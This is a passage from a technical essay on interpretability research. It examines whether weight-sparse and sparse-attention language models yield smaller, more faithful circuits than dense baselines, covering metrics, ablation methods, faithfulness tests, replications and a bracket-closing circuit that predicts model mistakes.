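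The measured circuit size is an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller circuit. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to tune the search, and the early jobs gave much worse results than the later ones. Keeping the nodes that a gradient-based estimate ranked highest gave much larger circuits at every target loss. A careless search on the baseline model could therefore produce an apparent gain even if the sparse model were no easier to decompose.

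The last step is to average over tasks with the geometric mean. If $E_t$ is the number of edges for task $t$ and there are $n$ tasks, the average is

$$\left(E_1 \times E_2 \times \cdots \times E_n\right)^{1/n}$$

The geometric mean stops one huge circuit from dominating the result, but it gives a proportional change in a tiny circuit as much weight as the same proportional change in a large one. Suppose three circuits have 10, 100 and 1,000 edges. Their geometric mean is 100. If a regularizer shrinks the first to 1 edge and expands the last to 5,000, the mean falls to 79, even though the total number of edges rises from 1,110 to 5,101.

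### What weight sparsity achieved

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, gradually increasing the share of zeros to about 99.9% in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, but more mildly, leaving about one in four nonzero.

They wrote 20 tasks for these models, such as choosing the right closing bracket or deciding whether a variable holds a string or a set. The 16-fold difference between sparse and dense circuits mentioned earlier is in the number of edges. It was roughly the same at every target loss they tried, so it didn't depend on choosing 0.15. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the model does depend on those nodes. This doesn't show that the pruned circuit computes the answer in the same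 way as the full model, and a later replication has made that more important to check.

Sparser weights make predictions worse at a fixed model size, but widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves predictions and makes circuits smaller. Gao and colleagues have not been able to extend this trend beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also found that longer training usually improved the loss but made the circuits larger, which is another reason to compare models with similar losses.

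The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because the fastest units on a GPU multiply solid blocks of numbers, and models with scattered nonzero weights can't use them. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those units can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect such models to reach the frontier. They suggest studying small sparse models for patterns that may also occur in larger dense ones, or training a sparse model as a counterpart to an existing dense model.

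### The circuit that closes a string

The clearest of their circuits has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It decides whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains, it works in four steps:

1. The token with the opening quotation mark writes to the residual stream, using one channel for single marks and another for double marks.
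2. Two neurons in the first MLP read those channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it classifies them.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the token where the detector was active and copies the classifier's value from there.
4. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

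An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies information, called values, mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. In this circuit, the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. The query seems nearly constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all the training text, the model's loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

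A circuit this small is easy to follow from beginning to end, but its parts may have other uses. The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel connect to the rest of the model through 41 edges, and this task uses just nine of them. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across the whole training text.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day, including time spent removing unneeded nodes that the automatic search had left in. Their diagram of the bracket-counting circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. They judged the omitted parts to be redundant and rescaled some of the remaining signals to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition. Sizes in such diagrams therefore can't be compared with sizes from an automatic search.

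### Sparse attention added after training

Another approach takes less compute because it starts from a finished model and makes only its attention sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues did this for GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). An edge is a link through which one token receives information from another in a particular attention head. In ordinary attention, every earlier token contributes at least a little. Draye and colleagues added a gate to each edge. The gate is open with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ is the key and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

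Fine-tuning then minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the model's next-token loss at or below a limit $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} \le \tau$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is below the limit and eases when the loss goes above it. This controls for capability better than a fixed penalty does, because the experimenter decides beforehand how much loss to accept.

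| Model | Original loss | Loss after fine-tuning | Attention edges kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The losses rose slightly, but OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. GPT-2 was fine-tuned on passages of 64 tokens, so 0.22% is fewer than ten open links per head.

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues scored each head or edge by how much the model's preference for the right answer changed when they replaced that component's activation with its value on a misleading prompt. They then added components to the circuit, highest-scoring first, until it accounted for 90% of the preference. On a task where GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the circuit had 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across their tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4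 to 97 times fewer edges.

The reduction in edges is less informative than the reduction in heads. Training directly minimized the number of open links, and a closed link can't be part of a circuit, so some reduction in edges was almost certain. Training didn't directly minimize the number of heads, which fell much less. Neither count would show whether computation had moved from attention into the MLPs, which had no penalty. Because the comparison was with the original models, it also doesn't separate the effect of the gates from that of the extra training.

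The search may have been harder on the dense models as well. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone changes little, so both get low scores even though the model needs one of them. The search may then add many less useful heads before it adds either of these. If fine-tuning removes such duplicates, ranking heads one at a time becomes more reliable, but the learned masks described earlier might find a much smaller circuit in the dense model too.

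In a second experiment, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers, on both versions of GPT-2. They then measured which attention components carry one latent's influence on another. In the sparse model, 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of that influence. When a prompt asked for the opposite of "large", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence of latents for "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. Analyzing each prompt took minutes instead of hours in the sparse model, because closed links have no influence and can be skipped.

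### What the count depends on

Circuit size can vary greatly within the same model, depending on the units used to build the circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a dense model, Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences where the verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The parents are". They built some circuits from the activations of MLP neurons and others from the coordinates of the MLP's output, which is those activations multiplied by one matrix. The circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller.

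They scored each circuit's faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, measured with only the circuit intact ($C$), with every node ablated ($\varnothing$) and with the whole model intact ($M$). If those preferences are 4.5, 0 and 5, faithfulness is 0.9. The formula has the same form as loss recovered, so two models can again have different denominators.

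The method of choosing nodes mattered too. With a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons. Counting connections gives a different impression, because they needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. The studies also differ in most of their other definitions:

| Study | Nodes | Edges | Value of ablated nodes | Requirement |
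|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Neurons, attention channels, residual reads and writes | Nonzero weights | Mean over training text | Task loss of 0.15 |
| Draye and colleagues | Attention heads | Links between tokens | Zero or mean, whichever gives the smaller circuit | 90% of the preference |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons, counted separately at each token | Estimated influence of one neuron on another | Mean over a dataset | Faithfulness near 1 |

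Counting weights as edges gives weight-sparse models an advantage that doesn't depend on how many nodes they need. Suppose a circuit has 4 reads, 10 neurons and 4 writes. In a dense model, every neuron connects to all the reads and writes, giving 4 × 10 + 10 × 4 = 80 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model has one read and one write, the same 18 nodes have 20 edges. That could be a real gain, since the analyst has fewer connections to explain. But many of the 80 weights might be too small to matter, and they still count because Gao and colleagues prune nodes, not edges. They say pruning edges directly would be better. Reporting nodes as well as edges would also help, because a dense circuit with four times as many nodes of each kind has 16 times as many edges.

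The value given to ablated nodes determines which parts of a computation are counted. Gao and colleagues set each ablated node to its mean activation. They explain that using its activation on a paired prompt instead would leave the variable name intact in the task about strings and sets, because both prompts in a pair use the same name. The circuit could then omit the parts that look up the variable by name. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit must include those parts.

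Mean ablation is still lenient in another way. It can remove a node that hardly varies without hurting performance, even if later layers rely on the node's constant value, so a regularizer that makes activations more constant can shrink the circuits. A stricter test would replace each ablated activation with one from a randomly chosen piece of text. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass.

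A fixed target loss can favour either model. Suppose the dense model's own loss on a task is 0.01 and the sparse model's is 0.14. With a target of 0.15, the sparse model's circuit has to preserve almost everything the model does on that task, while the dense model's circuit can leave out much more. The sweep over target losses reduces this concern for the 16-fold result. However, the pruning procedure also rescales and shifts the circuit's outputs to correct its confidence, and Gao and colleagues say they aren't sure this is justified.

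How far the result extends depends mostly on the tasks tested. Many of the 20 tasks depend on one or two earlier tokens, such as whether a loop began with "for" or "while". A regularizer could simplify how the model handles these local syntax rules without simplifying anything else. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their more complex tasks were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

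Smaller circuits can also have more complicated nodes. To test this, Gao and colleagues allowed each node only two values, one for "off" and one for "on". If a circuit still works with this restriction, an analyst needs to explain only when each node is on, not its exact strength. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, although the results were noisy. Sparser weights made circuits smaller but tended to make individual nodes harder to simplify.

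### A stronger dense baseline

The 16-fold figure is evidence for weight sparsity only if the dense circuits are about as small as a good analysis could make them, and Arora and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that. Gao and colleagues use MLP neurons as nodes, which avoids the worst choice in that comparison, but they also require their circuits to use individual channels of the residual stream. A dense model can read and write a direction that combines hundreds of channels as easily as a single channel. In a weight-sparse model, each extra channel uses some of the limited number of nonzero weights, so training favors keeping a concept in one channel.

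A dense circuit may therefore need many residual nodes, and far more edges, to represent a single concept. Arora and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much of the 16-fold difference this explains, because it used a different model, different tasks and a different search method. A direct test would compare Gao and colleagues' two models by counting only neurons, or would let the dense circuit use directions other than single channels.

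The age of the architecture may also matter. Gao and colleagues' dense model closely resembles GPT-2, from 2019, while Llama and many other recent models have gated MLPs, where one set of values controls how much of another set passes through. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model hold more features while keeping its activations sparse. This fits Cammarata's working hypothesis that ordinary architectural improvements have made neurons easier to interpret, but nobody has yet run the Python tasks on a modern dense baseline.

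Tigges and colleagues give more evidence that the neurons of dense and mixture-of-experts models are usable as they are. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Descriptions of single neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternatives were random passages.

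However, the percentage leaves out some neurons. According to inneratom-ai, Tigges and colleagues left one expert that is always active untouched, and counting it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%. The share can also fall while the number rises. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. A report that a regularizer has reduced the share of active units should therefore also give the number, especially if the regularized model is wider.

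These figures are far higher than Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons because they cover all of a model's predictions, while the 200 neurons explain only a preference between two forms of a verb. Even for a single prompt, a more complete circuit can be large. When Arora and colleagues asked a Llama model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons had a substantial influence. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

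A large circuit can still be readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Such a circuit would seem complicated if measured by its neuron count, even though someone could read most of it. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they steered models about as well with unmodified neurons as with trained methods. The neurons were usually less accurate at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

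These studies don't refute the advantage of weight-sparse models, because none of them compared neurons in dense models with neurons in weight-sparse ones. Arora and colleagues' 100,000 edges suggest that connections remain a problem in dense models even when the neurons are well chosen, and weight sparsity should help most with connections.

### Connections that a model can do without

If many of a dense model's connections do nothing useful, removing them would make the baseline simpler without any regularizer. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Anthropic researchers measured how many such connections a one-layer transformer has. They used a transcoder to describe the MLP, then multiplied the model's matrices together to get virtual weights, which give the direct effect of each token, position or transcoder latent on the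 others and on the output. The model has 2.9 million ordinary parameters and about 331 million virtual weights.

All the virtual weights pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so they can't be set independently. Some are useless or harmful side effects of others, which the researchers call interference weights. For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token "IN" has its largest direct effect on "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model mostly outweigh this effect, so it does little damage. But an analyst who read only the largest weights would think the model had learned it.

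The researchers scored each virtual weight by its estimated effect on the model's predictions and removed those with the least effect first. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more. So a large weight isn't necessarily an important one, and a count of a dense model's nonzero weights includes many that an analyst could ignore.

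The remaining 30% is still about 99 million virtual weights, or 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1%, which is roughly as many weights as the model has parameters, its performance suffered badly. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, though many only slightly. The researchers estimated that the most helpful 2.4% provide 90% of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% provide 99%. They suspect that a much sparser description would require different units, not just a better way of ranking these weights.

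These percentages don't transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' dense circuits, because virtual weights are products of the model's matrices and editing a single parameter can't delete just one. But the same procedure would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could remove the least effective connections from the regularized model and its baseline until each had lost the same amount of performance, then count the remaining connections in the same units. If the dense circuits shrank much more than the sparse ones, part of the original 16-fold difference came from connections that contributed little to the dense model's performance.

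## Whether the small circuits are the ones the model uses

A pruned circuit can give the right answers without computing them the way the full model does. When that happens, the circuit's size is a poor guide to how much an analyst would have to explain, and comparing the sizes of two such circuits can't show that one model is easier to decompose than another. Researchers therefore test whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it matches what the unaltered model computes.

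### Four tests of faithfulness

Sufficiency is how well the circuit performs a task on its own, and necessity is how much the model's performance suffers without it. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, calculate both from $Q$, the average preference for right answers over wrong ones:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{Q(\text{circuit alone})}{Q(\text{full model})}$$

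$$\text{necessity drop} = Q(\text{full model}) - Q(\text{model without the circuit})$$

If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's preference is 3.6, and ablating the circuit lowers the model's preference to 0.5, then sufficiency is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and the necessity drop is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

An unfaithful circuit can pass both the sufficiency and necessity tests. Pruning selects for sufficiency, so a high sufficiency score mainly shows that the search succeeded. Removing the circuit can cause a large drop in performance just because the circuit includes nodes required for every task, so researchers should also check that removing it doesn't hurt performance on other tasks.

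A third test is agreement on new inputs, preferably of a kind that the search didn't use. A faithful circuit should repeat the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Raw agreement, like plain accuracy, is misleading when one answer is rare, so Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, uses Cohen's kappa instead:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If a model labels 10% of images as alligators and a circuit never does, both are 0.9 and kappa is 0.

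Causal scrubbing, which other researchers proposed in 2022, is the strictest of the four. Under this test, if an explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, swapping them should not affect performance. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its value with any other value it takes on ordinary text should not affect performance either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this standard, but they defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than it helps.

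### A replication and a nonsense task

In February 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication that challenges this argument. It used models trained on simple English stories instead of Python code, and three tasks. In the first, the model had to follow a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". In the second, the phrase mentioned two people, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person. In the third, the model chose between a period and a question mark.

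The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss, this time counted in nodes. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. In the two-name task, for example, one node distinguished female from male first names and lowered the score of "him" when the name was female.

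The researcher then changed the first task so that the target was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Although this is nonsense as English, pruning still found a circuit that did it with more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. That difference is somewhat reassuring, and the nonsense circuit may contain some parts the model uses, because the model does distinguish male from female names. But since pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, it can also find one that does the real task differently from the model.

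A nonsense task would be a useful control when comparing two models, as random networks are for SAE scores. If circuits for the nonsense task were also many times smaller in the sparse model than in the dense one, the small circuits for real tasks might only show that pruning can repurpose sparse models more easily.

The real circuits had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last token to the person's name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes for that head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. Anyone who studied only the circuit would have missed how the full model finds the name.

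Other nodes had different roles in the pruned and original models. One node's activation was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another identified questions in the pruned model, but in the original its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

The clearest failure came from testing new inputs. In the two-name task, every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules would give the right pronoun. One is to match the gender of the first name, and the other is to take the opposite of the second name's gender. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. In a prompt about Leo and Peter, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

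The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. The researcher pruned it 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender prompts, as a circuit that implemented only the second rule would. The full model may use both rules to some extent, and these circuits would then contain part of its computation. But an analyst who relied on them would still expect failures that the full model doesn't have.

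The researcher also ranked nodes by how much the full model's loss rose when each was removed, and checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. All the circuits examined did poorly on this check. This is weaker evidence, because the missing nodes were often active on most tokens and had no obvious meaning. The researcher suspects they act like constants that keep activations in their normal range.

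### How ablation can make a circuit work

One possible cause is that the ablated parts cancel each other. Suppose three nodes affect a model's preference for "him" over "her" on a certain prompt. Node A adds 4, node B subtracts 4 and node C adds 1. Pruning keeps C and sets A and B to zero:

| Node A | Node B | Preference for "him" |
|---|---|---:|
| Active | Active | 1 |
| Ablated | Ablated | 1 |
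| Ablated | Active | −3 |
| Active | Ablated | 5 |

The circuit containing only C reproduces the full model's preference exactly. But A and B still affect the answer, since removing only A reverses it. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find large sets whose effects happen to cancel on the prompts it uses.

The same freedom may explain the nonsense task. Some nodes may slightly raise the score of "is" after male names while others lower it, so the full model never predicts "is" there. If pruning removes mostly the nodes that lower the score, the pruned model predicts "is". Gao and colleagues may well be right that unusual states usually hurt performance, but a search that optimizes performance selects for the unusual states that improve it.

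A second cause is normalization, which divides activations by a measure of their overall size. Suppose the activations before the last normalization have length 50 in the full model, including a component of 10 in the direction that favours the right answer. Dividing by the length gives a signal of 0.2. Now suppose a circuit keeps nodes that supply only 2 of that 10, and ablating the other nodes shrinks the total length to 5. The signal is then 0.4, twice the original, even though ablation removed four fifths of the component that favours the right answer.

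The replication confirmed that activations before the final normalization were smaller in pruned models. To block the effect, the researcher froze normalization by making the pruned model divide by the sizes recorded in the full model. In the example, the signal would then be 2/50, or 0.04, and the circuit would need more nodes. With normalization frozen, circuits did become much larger at a given loss.

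Freezing normalization did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. With it frozen, circuits for the two-name task generalized better to same-gender prompts in a model with 3,072 residual channels but worse in one with 1,024. The worse result surprised the researcher. An unlucky choice of pruning settings may have caused it, because each model's settings came from a single tuning search and its 100 runs therefore weren't fully independent.

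The value given to ablated nodes also matters. The replication used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. The researcher later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it gave a circuit of around 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task, about ten times as many as zero ablation. That difference is nearly as large as the 16-fold gap between Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense models. Using zero ablation also limits what the replication shows about their circuits, which used mean ablation. Zeroing nodes probably shrinks activations more than holding them at their averages, so the normalization effect may have been weaker in the original study.

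### Ablating random and adversarial subsets

The researcher concluded that the problem was the pruning algorithm and that the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. A better search might find faithful circuits in the same models.

In the discussion of the replication, someone who works on parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler components, proposed a way to build one. The search would ablate a different random subset of the nodes outside the circuit each time, instead of ablating all of them at once. If those nodes are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter which of them are active. In the example above, two of the four combinations leave only one of A and B active, and both give the wrong preference, so the search would have to keep A and B in the circuit.

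Random subsets can still miss a rare harmful combination. A stricter version uses an adversary, a second optimization that searches for the most damaging subset. Without limits, the adversary could exploit random noise on a single input and break even a faithful circuit. One solution is to make it choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs. According to the proposal, this kind of ablation also removes the need to freeze normalization. That makes sense, since a circuit that depends on small activations should fail when many of the other nodes are active again.

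Some work on parameter decomposition has already replaced complete ablation with this approach, after pruned graphs showed similar problems there. The same commenter suspected that recent studies of neuron circuits in dense models have these problems too, but hadn't checked. If so, some dense circuits are also too small, and stricter tests would affect both sides of the comparison.

### Evidence from necessity tests

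Gao and colleagues knew that mean ablation might remove variation the model needs, so they ablated each circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance collapsed, and removing larger circuits did slightly more damage. The circuits therefore can't be entirely artificial, but this doesn't conflict with the replication, because a node can be essential to the full model and do something different in the pruned one.

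Sheng and Fu (2026) ran a more selective test in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained models to predict the next step of short proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some proofs used one rule and others combined several. In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, they ablated the nodes that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

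The ablated nodes therefore weren't ones that every task needs. Sheng and Fu also compared subsets of them with similar nodes from elsewhere in the circuit, and which group was more selective depended on the task.

Yan and colleagues report a less favourable result. They trained a model the size of GPT-2 with about 68% of its main weights at zero, and extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of them, completing code documentation and working out which of two people receives something, the necessity drop was near zero or negative, meaning that removing the supposed circuit did no harm or even helped. The model was much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest ones. A poor search could also explain the result, because Yan and colleagues ranked units by an estimate of their influence instead of learning masks.

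On the other two tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about as small as those from a method that starts with an ordinary GPT-2. This method replaces each weight matrix $W$ with a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$, and then fine-tunes the nonzero values. The resulting model had nearly the same loss as the sparse model (3.44 against 3.45), and the method used less than 1% as much text. Some of the advantage in circuit size may therefore not require training a sparse model from scratch.

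Sheng and Fu's other results give reason to be cautious about claims that a sparse and a dense model share a circuit. They compared the ten highest-ranked attention heads in each model's circuits and found an overlap of 0.67, measured as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. But many heads had tied scores, and the software listed tied heads in a fixed order. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. For groups of connections, it was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random choice weighted by score. A list of shared components is therefore not enough evidence that small sparse models will reveal patterns also found in dense ones.

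### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, studies single weights instead of circuits. The researchers removed one weight at a time and left the rest of the model intact, so the effects of multiple ablated nodes could not cancel out. For each weight, they found the tokens where removing it changed the model's predictions most. A language model then tried to describe those tokens by writing up to 100 short Python functions, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

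To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true, and then everywhere except where it was false. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored where function $f$ is true, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

The inverse score uses the same formula with the weight restored where $f$ is false. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where $f$ is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it where $f$ is false leaves an increase of 0.0009, so the inverse score is 0.1. The final score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse score, which is 0.9 here. A weight passes if its final score is at least 0.75.

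A function that was always true would have perfect recovery, and the experimenters could not detect the problem from its inverse score, which would be 0. They therefore rejected any function that was true at more than half of all positions. Under that rule, a function that picked positions at random would score about 0.5 at most.

They then tested the best function for each weight on new text, and finally on ten separate samples of new text, counting only weights that passed reliably:

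| Model | Original text | New text | Reliable on ten samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights in the MLP layers. The two story models, both from the replication, are the best comparison because they have the same architecture. Without new text, the sparse model's rate would have been only 1.6 times the dense model's, but on the strictest measure it was 6.4 times as high. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

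The rates also don't account for how many weights are nonzero. About 98% of the sparse story model's weights are zero, so 10,000 positions in its weight matrices hold about 200 nonzero weights. Of these, 19 would pass and 181 would not. In the dense model, 150 of the same 10,000 positions would pass and 9,850 would not. The dense model has more explained weights in total, but the sparse model leaves far fewer for an analyst to explain.

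Part of the gap may come from differences in how strongly single weights affect the output. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed reliably. The dense models had very few weights with effects that large, and small effects are harder to tell from noise. Dense models may also spread one understandable function over many weights, which this test would count as a failure. Finally, the sparse story model may have learned less, which would leave less to explain.

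The functions describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. Most of them check for particular tokens, and few depend on tokens more than two or three positions away. But context matters for one weight in the circuit for closing strings, which stops the model from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, while one that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83. This is evidence that the weight has this role in the full model, but it can't show whether the circuit around it is complete.

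### The size advantage under stricter rules

Zhang's study comes closest to rechecking the size advantage. For 100 types of image, it compares circuits in DeiT-III, an image model, before and after pruning removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights. Each circuit had to reproduce its own model's decisions, including its mistakes. The divisor at every normalization step could not be smaller than in the full model, which prevents the magnification described above. For each type of image, Zhang cut down the circuits until they had the same kappa, then compared their sizes.

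The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, and the pruned models' circuits contained between 15.6% and 15.9%. Fine-tuning after pruning explained only part of the increase. The pruned models' circuits had about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense model's, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. They contained a slightly larger share of the weights that remained.

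The comparison between dense and sparse models depended on the controls and on the order of the training images. Without the limit on normalization, kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense circuits but only from 0.74 to about 0.70 for the circuits at 90% sparsity, which made the sparser models look better. In one test on 20 types of image, the circuits of a model at 90% sparsity contained a larger share of the model's nodes than the dense circuits did, by 1.5 percentage points when the training images were shuffled and 6.1 points when they were sorted by type.

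Zhang also checked that the dense circuits were important to the model. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without fine-tuning, then restored the removed weights that lay inside the dense circuit for one type of image, and repeated this for each of the 100 types. Added up over all the types, this undid 93% of the damage to the model's predictions for the type whose circuit was restored. Restoring as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

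These results do not refute Gao and colleagues, whose models were sparse during training. Zhang suggests that a model trained under a sparsity constraint can organize its computation around that constraint, while pruning after training only removes weights from an already organized computation. Training the same image model with sparse weights from the start would test this idea, but Zhang did not do so.

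Nobody appears to have published a stricter test of whether models trained to be sparse have smaller circuits. The researcher behind the replication called for choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then comparing circuit sizes again. Stricter rules would probably enlarge the circuits in both kinds of model, and the 16-fold ratio could rise or fall. At equal loss, the sparse model is usually wider, so a search has more nodes to choose from, but each node in the dense model has more connections through which ablation can affect other nodes.

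## Whether better scores help people predict and change the model

If regularization has made a model easier to decompose, the model should also be easier to predict or control than its baseline, for the same effort. Faithful circuits and accurate latent descriptions don't guarantee this. Testing it takes more work than computing an SAE score, but comes closer to what the scores are supposed to measure.

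### Predicting mistakes from the bracket circuit

The clearest example of a successful prediction is the one mentioned at the start, about the list-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a weight-sparse model. The model sees the start of a Python list, either flat or nested inside another list, and has to close it with one bracket or two. In the circuit that the researchers extracted by pruning and manual clean-up, this takes four steps:

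1. Each open bracket writes to three residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in layer 2 combines these channels into one signal and averages it over all the tokens so far. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it gives every token equal weight.
3. The head writes the average to another residual channel, where a larger value stands for deeper nesting.
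4. A head in layer 4 compares this value with a threshold. If the value is higher, the head pushes the model towards two closing brackets.

The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so the model should make mistakes on long nested lists and on flat lists that follow stray brackets. In this invented example, each open bracket adds 1 to the signal and the threshold is 0.15:

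| Input | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. A code comment containing unmatched open brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and long nested lists made even the unpruned model close them with only one. The mistakes on long lists also closely followed the value in the nesting channel. This match is stronger evidence for the explanation than the mistakes alone, because many things could make a model fail on long inputs.

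The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't specific to weight-sparse models, which is encouraging for their plan to learn about dense models from sparse ones. But the prediction doesn't distinguish the two kinds of model, since it was right about both. If the sparse model had an advantage here, it was that it made the prediction easier to find. To test that, someone would have to spend a day analyzing a dense model's bracket mechanism to see whether they reach the same prediction. Others would have to try to break the model without looking inside it, because long lists and stray brackets are fairly obvious things to try.

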